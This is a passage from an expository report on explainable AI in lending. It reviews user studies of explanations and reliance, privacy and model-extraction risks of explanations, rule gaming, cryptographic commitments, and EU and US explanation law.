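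- **Prediction.** Can she tell what the model will output for a new applicant?
- **Trust.** Does she regard the model as fair and accurate?
- **Error-catching.** Does she notice when a recommendation is wrong?
- **Decision quality.** How often is her final decision right?

The last of these depends partly on how often the model is right. If the model is right with probability p, she accepts its right answers with probability a, and she replaces its wrong answers with right ones with probability r, then

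accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

An explanation that makes her more willing to accept the model's output, right or wrong, raises a and lowers r. If the model is right 90% of the time, this could improve her decisions on average while leaving her almost unable to catch the model's mistakes.

### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York City apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. In the main two-by-two design, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

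In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model only about as closely as people using the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. Both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

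To test whether people would catch the model's errors, the experiment used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights could have worked this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see them. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

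In the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, visible weights did harm again among participants who saw no warning, but made essentially no difference among those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, where people busy with the weights may not notice that the apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, since people who could see the weights had often just guessed that the model would predict a high price, and that guess stayed on the screen. The harm also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

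Information overload could also explain the results for the visible eight-feature model, which gave people the most to read. The group that saw this model was the worst at guessing their model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates of ordinary prices. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

An engineer looking for faults is in a different position from the participants, who were members of the public working through a series of apartments. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for an error to design the misleading apartments around, the same visible weights made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

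### Trust after a disappointing grade

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied trust among 103 students in an online course. Other students graded their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much each student was told about this process, then asked them about the grading. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counts as disappointing if it was more than two points below the student's own assessment.

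| What the student saw | Grade as expected | Disappointing grade |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Also an explanation of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Also the original grades and how they changed | 3.89 | 2.77 |

When students saw only their grade, those who were disappointed with it trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared when students also saw a paragraph of explanation, but returned when they were given the additional figures. Averaged over all the students, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust.

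Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a medium amount of transparency, but the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule. The six groups averaged about 17 students each. The gap narrowed partly because satisfied students reported less trust, although that drop could be due to chance. Students also learned from the explanation that the procedure corrected for harsh graders, so it reassured them as well as informing them.

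Lower trust may be justified, for example when a student finds that one grader gave her a far lower mark than the rest. The experiment did not test whether students could tell an accurate grade from an inaccurate one, so it can't show which level of detail left them with the right amount of trust.

### The average effect of an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies of AI advice given with explanations, some earlier than the two experiments and some later. It addresses whether explanations improve decisions, but it doesn't replicate either experiment. It covers only decisions with a right or wrong answer, leaves out studies in which people predict the model's output, and doesn't measure trust.

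Haag measures each effect as the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the standard deviation. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52, but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, 0.09 is a little under one point. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and averaged 0.28 in high-risk studies. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar past cases) made no significant difference.

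A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In an experiment with 257 medical students, explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*). The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the gain in those cases added about 4.6 points to overall accuracy. To cancel that gain, explanations would have to lower accuracy by more than 17 points in the other 27% of cases. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore see an improvement while its doctors missed more of the AI's mistakes.

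### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations on puzzles in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. They divided 100 university students into five groups of 20. One group had no help, and the others saw an AI system's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for each option. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was right for six of them.

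When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation chose the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Each student saw four wrong AI answers, so these rates correspond to 13 of 80 cases and 30 of 80. The differences across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055).

Even a significant difference between the groups would not have shown that the explanations caused it. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. The groups also did not all solve the same puzzles, because the researchers chose puzzles to give each group six right answers and four wrong ones.

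In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from errors. They also reported significantly better results when people were shown probabilities. They dropped both claims in the revised paper. There they concluded that nothing shown alongside the AI's answer significantly improved results on the visual puzzles compared with the answer alone, and that the best form of support depends on the task.

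The students with explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% against 75.8%. By the formula above, their accuracy was 57.0%, against 60.5% for the students without explanations, a much smaller gap than the one between their recovery rates. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the group with explanations would be more accurate, at 77% against 72%. The rates are too uncertain to take these figures literally, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Still, the possible reversal is a reason for caution about experiments in which the AI is wrong far more often than the one a bank would use.

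A second experiment, with questions from law school admission tests, had a very different result. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's written explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 55.5% for those who saw explanations by human experts. Students who saw the AI's explanations also corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%.

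Other experiments have found results closer to Haag's average. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study that gave 320 participants GPT-4o's predictions about people's incomes and students' results. Some participants also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't make them follow the AI more often than neutral ones did.

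A trade-press article, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a similar pattern in the real work of screening entries to a social-impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding a written explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further.

### One side of the argument or both

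Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text for readers who can't easily check an answer themselves. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each kind of text and gave each participant eight problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half the problems correctly, and the participants judged which answers were right.

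| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are more mixed. People who read the raw chain of thought accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and they were as accurate overall as the two-sided group. The summary also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, though by less than the two-sided arguments did.

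People shown the two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most if approving a bad loan costs the bank much more than refusing a good one. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

### Why a longer explanation can fail

Overload is one reason people may not decide better when they are shown more, but a short, fluent argument might also mislead them. They may take a good explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for the raw chain of thought. Yet a different model had written the argument afterwards, with instructions to defend the answer. People who found a chain of thought helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time,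 although only half of all the answers were right.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that fits this account. Among 301 participants, longer explanations increased confidence in the AI's answers without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a smaller experiment on the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer and stayed about the same after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. But explanations don't always increase confidence. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions with either of two kinds of explanation or with none.

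People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors inserted into some of the texts. The most popular format overall set out a plan and then carried it out. Readers found the faulty step 57.1% of the time in that format, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct texts in the planned format, compared with 7.7% in plain text. Each person saw each format only once in this task, so the difference in false alarms probably amounts to about three extra cases, but the difference in finding the faulty step is harder to dismiss.

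Readers' ability to check an explanation may matter more than its length. In a law school question, the reader can compare each claim with the passage in front of her. A verbal explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check because she first has to translate it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason for their contrasting results, along with differences in the AI models and the quality of the explanations.

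The instructions to the AI may also have contributed. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option for the law school questions, but asked Claude to explain only its best choice for the puzzles. Students answering the law school questions could therefore compare the case for the AI's answer with comments on the other options, much as Palod and colleagues' two-sided group could.

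*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides more direct evidence that explanations help when people can check them. In a question-answering task, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Similarly, a loan officer could check "the applicant's debt ratio is 45%" against the application, but she would find little to check in "the applicant's overall profile suggests elevated risk".

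### How much detail for which purpose?

If people need to predict a model's output, the best-supported choice is to show them the whole model, provided it is short. Two large experiments support this, and in both, people predicted worse when they saw eight weights than when they saw two. Better prediction would help a loan officer who has to apply the model without a computer, but it isn't evidence that she would apply it more wisely.

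A brief account of the procedure may help restore trust among people who have just had bad news. The evidence for this is mainly Kizilcec's small experiment, and we can't tell from it whether the restored trust was deserved.

Showing people more detail about the model did not reliably help them catch errors. A warning about the unusual apartment worked better, and asking people for their own estimate first may have helped too. The bank could do both without revealing anything about the model, though it would need a way to detect unusual applicants. Confidence figures might also help, but they can't expose an error that the model makes with high confidence. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the law school questions, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only the answers.

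Most of the improvement in final decisions usually comes from the recommendation itself rather than an explanation of it. The law school result is an exception, so the bank would have to test explanations on its own loan officers and cases, and count how often officers accept wrong recommendations separately from how often they reject correct ones.

There is less evidence on experts. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate tasks to an AI. Experts who were first given an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. A general explanation before the work starts may therefore help an experienced loan officer decide which applications to leave to the model, even if explaining each recommendation would not.

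We also do not yet know what users lose when a company shows them a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read the raw text made slightly more correct judgements overall, and people who read the summary accepted slightly fewer errors, but only 25 people read each.

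## What may outsiders be shown, and what must they be shown?

Whatever the bank tells an applicant can also reach its competitors, fraudsters and people curious about its other customers. An explanation that helps her may expose someone else's data, reveal the model or make its predictions less reliable. The law requires some disclosures anyway, so the bank needs to know how serious these risks are and which of them legally justify disclosing less.

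### Other people's records

The bank trained its model on past customers' records, and an explanation can reveal whether a particular person's record was among them. Researchers call an attempt to find this out *membership inference*. It matters most when being in the data is itself sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

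It can work because models often respond differently to the records they were trained on. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and rejection away from those records, so small changes to one of them hardly affect the output, which means its gradient is small. A new record is more likely to lie near the boundary, where gradients are larger.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used six datasets to test whether gradient explanations reveal if a record was in a model's training data. Guessing would be right half the time. The explanations revealed membership for shopping records with 600 features and for Texas hospital stays with 6,170. For census records and a dataset on diabetic patients, both of which have far fewer features, inferring membership from the explanations was no more accurate than guessing.

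The difference may come from *overfitting*, when a model fits its training data much better than new data. The model of Texas hospital stays was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. The census model was correct on 85% of both, which left an attacker little to detect. But overfitting isn't enough for the attack to work. The image models overfitted badly, and the attack still failed on them because gradients varied so much from one picture to the next.

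A loan model with a few features and many past customers looks more like the census model, so this risk is probably small for the bank. The risks from different disclosures also don't simply add up. When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with the model's predictions, the attack did no better than with the more revealing of the two alone.

SmoothGrad resisted the attack completely. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to its use of noisy inputs unlike any real record, which can also make the explanation less faithful. The bank would be giving up some explanation quality to protect privacy.

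Explanations by example are far more dangerous. Suppose the bank justifies a rejection by showing the applicant the past customers whose records most influenced the decision. Those records are training data, so the explanation itself leaks them. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the whole training set this way when the data had many features. Members of minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

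Shokri and colleagues were the first to demonstrate membership leaks through explanations, according to *DeepLeak* (2026), which also lists later work on other kinds. Counterfactuals and global explanations can leak membership too, and Shapley values can reveal the private inputs of the person whose case they explain. One defence is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can matter. A method M is ε-differentially private if

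P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible explanations. With ε = 0.1, including a customer's record can make an explanation at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε protects her better but requires more noise. If the bank adds the noise to the explanation itself, two identical applicants can also receive different explanations.

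### A model given away by its explanations

Companies often want to keep a model secret because it was expensive to build. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show how little explaining it takes to give one away. A linear model has the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and its gradient is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d) for every input. That is the complete list of weights. Suppose the bank's score is half a point for every thousand of income, minus two points for every percentage point of debt ratio. A gradient explanation for any applicant would be (0.5, −2), and she could then score all her friends.

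Interventional Shapley values do little to hide a linear model's weights, since each value is a weight times the feature's distance from its average. If an applicant earns 40,000, the average is 50,000 and income gets −5 points, she can divide −5 by −10 (the difference in thousands) to recover the weight of 0.5 points per thousand.

Counterfactuals can be just as revealing. The bank tells the applicant with debts of 18,000 that an income of 45,000 would have got her the loan. If she suspects that the bank uses a debt ratio, she can work out that the limit is 40% of income, which is half of the bank's two-line rule. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses this risk for more complicated models.

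Neural networks take longer to copy, but explanations still make copying much faster. A network with d features and one hidden layer of h neurons has dh + h weights. Each prediction reveals one number, while each gradient reveals d numbers. With 100 features and 50 neurons, there are 5,050 weights to find, so a copier needs thousands of predictions but might need only about 50 gradients. Milli and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a number of gradients proportional to h log h is enough, regardless of the number of features.

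Their experiments support this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, reports that a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 predicted labels. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries needed roughly tenfold.

These copiers could choose their own inputs and received exact gradients. A bank that explains only real decisions, and does so in words, would reveal a complicated model much more slowly. But one exact explanation is enough to copy a linear model. The easiest models to explain are therefore the hardest to keep secret once explained, and a bank that adopts a readable model should probably assume that others will learn it. Developers of language models face a similar problem with raw chains of thought, which they withhold partly so that competitors can't train on them.

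### Rules that people can game

Publishing a rule can also make it work less well. A bank doesn't know whether an applicant will repay, so it uses a *proxy*, a feature that goes along with repayment. Applicants who know the rule can easily change some proxies without becoming more likely to repay.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and half of them have at least 5,000 in savings. Of those with savings, 95% would repay, compared with 80% of the others. The bank then announces that it looks for savings of 5,000 on the day of the application. Half of the people without savings borrow the money from a relative for a day. Now 750 applicants seem to have savings, and 675 of them would repay if the 250 who borrowed from relatives are typical of their group. The repayment rate among people who pass the test has fallen from 95% to 90%, although nobody's finances have changed.

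If the applicants had instead responded by saving 5,000 over two years, that might have made them more likely to repay, in which case publishing the rule would have done some good. Whether publication is harmful depends on how easily people can change the proxy without changing what it predicts. Nobody can game a rule about age, for example, and ten years of payments are hard to fake.

Public officials have the same concern. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) draws on interviews with 27 people involved in public-sector machine learning across five OECD countries, most of them public servants and contractors. Veale examines preventing gaming alongside trust in the system and better decisions. Interviews can show how practitioners think about gaming, but they can't measure how much accuracy a rule would lose if it were published. An organisation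 that withholds a rule to prevent gaming should be able to say which features people could manipulate, and how.

The risk of gaming is a weaker reason to keep a model secret from an organisation's own staff than from the public. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on 27 interviews and recommends transparency tools for managers and front-line staff. A bank could show a loan officer which features its model uses without telling the public. She could still misuse that knowledge, for instance by rounding a borderline figure in favour of an applicant she likes.

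### Disclosing too much

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), point out that disclosure can also keep outsiders from learning what they should. An organisation can release so much material that readers spend their time on trivia and miss what matters, and it can do this deliberately while complying with a transparency rule.

Suppose a regulator asks whether the bank's model uses postcodes, and the bank sends her 40,000 pages of code, data descriptions and meeting minutes, with the answer on one page. At two minutes a page, reading everything would take her more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Although the bank has hidden nothing, she is hardly better off than if it had refused to answer.

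Ananny and Crawford argue more broadly that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or being able to change it. Someone who discovers a harmful rule but has no power to challenge it gains little. They also think that people who want to hold a system to account should look at how it works with the institutions around it, because the code alone may not contain the answer.

Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often organisations bury information on purpose. The overload is real, though, since people in the apartment-price experiments seemed to struggle with as few as eight visible weights. Disclosing less would still be a mistake, because journalists and researchers can search 40,000 pages with software, and language models have made this much easier. The better remedy is for the bank to answer the regulator's question directly and supply the documents as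 evidence.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, proposes instead to prove something about a rule without disclosing it. The paper argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that some rules have to stay partly secret. For example, a tax authority that published how it chooses returns to audit would help tax cheats. The authority can still show *procedural regularity*, meaning that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

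This takes two cryptographic tools. The bank publishes a *commitment* before making any decisions, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the bank from changing it later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank could use one to prove that the rule it committed to, applied to an applicant's data, gives the result she received.

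The bank's scorecard makes a good example. It gives 2 points for savings and 1 for owning a home, among other things, and approves anyone with at least 7. One standard kind of commitment uses two public numbers, here 2 and 3, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. For each weight w, the bank picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = 2^w × 3^r (remainder after dividing by 23).

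1. For savings, w = 2 and the bank picks r = 5. Then 2² × 3⁵ = 972, so it publishes the remainder, 6.
2. For a home, w = 1 and the bank picks r = 2. Then 2 × 3² = 18, so it publishes 18.
3. An applicant has savings and a home but nothing else on the scorecard. The bank tells her that she scored 3 and that her random numbers add up to 7.
4. She multiplies the two published numbers, 6 × 18 = 108, and gets a remainder of 16. She then works out 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496, which also has a remainder of 16. Her score matches the published commitments.

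The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the commitments is a commitment to the sum of the weights. She can't work out the weight for savings from the 6, because a weight of 1 with a random number of 1 would also give 6. With numbers this small, the bank could find that alternative too and later claim that the weight had been 1. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find another weight and random number that give the same commitment.

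Telling her the score still reveals a little about the weights. Someone with a home and nothing else would learn that a home is worth 1 point. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can show that her score is below 7 without revealing the score. Since every applicant checks against the same published numbers, they can all be confident that the bank used the same weights.

None of this shows that the rule is fair. The bank could commit to a rule that rejects everyone from a poor district, apply it consistently and pass every check. The proof also gives the applicant no reason for her rejection and no advice. She might use it to discover that a clerk entered her monthly income as her yearly income, but only if she knows which data the bank used and can check them herself.

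The bank can prove further properties if someone states them precisely enough, for example that the rule ignores a certain feature. But fairness is rarely defined that precisely, and for large neural networks such proofs take far more computation than the decisions themselves. Another option is to let a court or regulator open the envelope later. The commitment then guarantees that they are examining the rule the bank really used, not one written for the hearing.

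### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

European law already requires much more than consistency. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, the credit company gave her information that suggested she had very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

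The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. A company can't satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of its model doesn't excuse it from the duty.

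The ruling favours something close to a counterfactual. The Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The Austrian court doesn't have to find this sufficient, so a bank that sends a single counterfactual can't be certain it has done enough. But a counterfactual suits the purpose the Court gives for the right, which is to let people understand and challenge the decision.

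Intelligible information is often not enough to check a decision, though. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to test whether the company was telling the truth, which was in doubt because her good score contradicted the refusal. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the list might contain other people's personal data.

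The Court ruled that a company that claims a trade secret, or says that an explanation would expose other people's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

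This resolves much of the conflict between secrecy and explanation, because a judge can read a formula without the company's competitors seeing it. But it is slow, and the judge has to be able to tell whether the formula is the one the company used. A commitment published beforehand would help the judge check this.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a person signs the final decision. The Court had already ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

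### Whom the AI Act's duties serve

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, a category that includes credit assessment. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank buys its loan model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 13 requires a provider to make its system transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The provider's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 13 gives a rejected applicant no right to see any of this information.

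According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the applicant has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the main points of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, the following dates apply to a loan model.

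| Duty | Whom it serves | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person an automated decision affects | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person a decision affects | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |

For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Article 13 applies from 2 August 2028.

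It is unclear when loan applicants can first use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives that date for the right. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a loan model as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right applies before then because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank could reply that no loan model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

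Article 111, another amended provision, favours the bank. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank that introduces its model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could avoid Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, an applicant can rely much more safely on the GDPR.

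Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The article adds most when a person makes the decision with the model's help, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

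### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting applicants, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify her. The lender can include the reasons in that notice or tell her she has a right to request them. It must give the principal reasons for the decision, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

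The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving a credit applicant more than four reasons for a denial is unlikely to help her. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason even if it would seem odd to her. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

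The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerns the duty to give specific reasons. That duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, so the Bureau could not have abolished it by changing the regulation.

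One of those changes does affect what regulators are likely to ask for. The Bureau removed the provisions that supported liability for *disparate impact* under the Act, although most commenters opposed the rule. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it and the group's defining characteristic is not an input. A federal regulator enforcing Regulation B now has less reason to demand statistics on how a model's results differ between groups. The notice given to an individual applicant doesn't show such differences, so it can't replace those statistics.

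### One rejection, different explanations

An explanation that satisfies one of these duties may not satisfy another. The full scorecard gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for savings and 1 for a home. An applicant who has a steady job but has missed payments and has no savings or home scores 4 points and needs 7.

The commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender to choose the principal reasons for denying an applicant credit. Both look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average, but one uses the average for all applicants and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. Here are some invented but consistent figures for a bank's applicants.

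| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who scored 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Savings | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Home | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Her biggest shortfall is in savings when she is compared with all applicants, but in missed payments, by a wide margin, when she is compared with those who just passed. The lender may use either method, so it could lawfully put either factor first. Shapley values have the same baseline problem. For a points system like this one, interventional Shapley values give the same shortfalls as the comparison with all applicants.

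A European counterfactual for the same person might read "with no missed payments, we would have approved you". That is true, since she would have had exactly 7 points, but it doesn't mention savings, which a US lender using the all-applicants method would have to list. The American notice could list a lack of savings first without telling her that savings alone would have brought her to only 6 points, so she might save for two years, apply again and be rejected again.

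A bank that operates in both places can avoid this conflict by giving the principal reasons and a counterfactual together, though the longer letter takes more effort to read and reveals more of the scorecard. Other differences are harder to cover in a standard letter. For example, if a loan officer had the final say, Article 86 would also require the bank to explain what part the model's recommendation played in the decision, which can't be calculated from the scorecard.

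All of these explanations concern the model that made the decision. Retraining can reverse the ranking of correlated features, so a bank that replaces its model every month should keep each old version, along with the averages it used, for as long as a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.

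## How should one choose a form of transparency for a given system?

The law requires the bank to disclose some things but lets it choose its model and, largely, its method of explanation. Researchers have argued for four ways of choosing: start from the task the explanation has to support, insist on an interpretable model, give each audience its own explanation, or make sure people can contest decisions even when nobody can explain them. A bank could combine parts of all four, but they fail in different ways, and none by itself stops the bank from picking the explanation that makes it look best.

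### Start from the task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. Sorting letters by postal code needs none, because engineers understand the problem well and can simply test the machine. A bank can count defaults, but it can't list every way in which a loan model might be unfair. It should therefore decide what an explanation is for, and then measure whether the explanation does that job. They describe three levels of testing:

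- **Application-grounded.** The people who will use the explanation do their real task with it. Loan officers would judge real applications, and the bank would compare the results with those of officers who had explanations written by a colleague.
- **Human-grounded.** Members of the public do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output or saying what would reverse it.
- **Functionally-grounded.** Nobody takes part. A computer scores the explanation on a formal measure, such as its length.

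Testing a form of transparency on real tasks gives the best evidence but takes the most effort. Formal measures take little effort, but they mean little until someone has shown that they track something people need. Simplified tasks can also mislead. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the weights of a model with few inputs were the best at predicting its output but worse at correcting a large mistake it made.

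Few researchers run such tests. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability, and only 128 of them (0.7%) reported a study with people. Many of the others may never have claimed to help people understand anything, so the percentage probably exaggerates the neglect. Still, 128 studies provide little support for all the formal measures in use.

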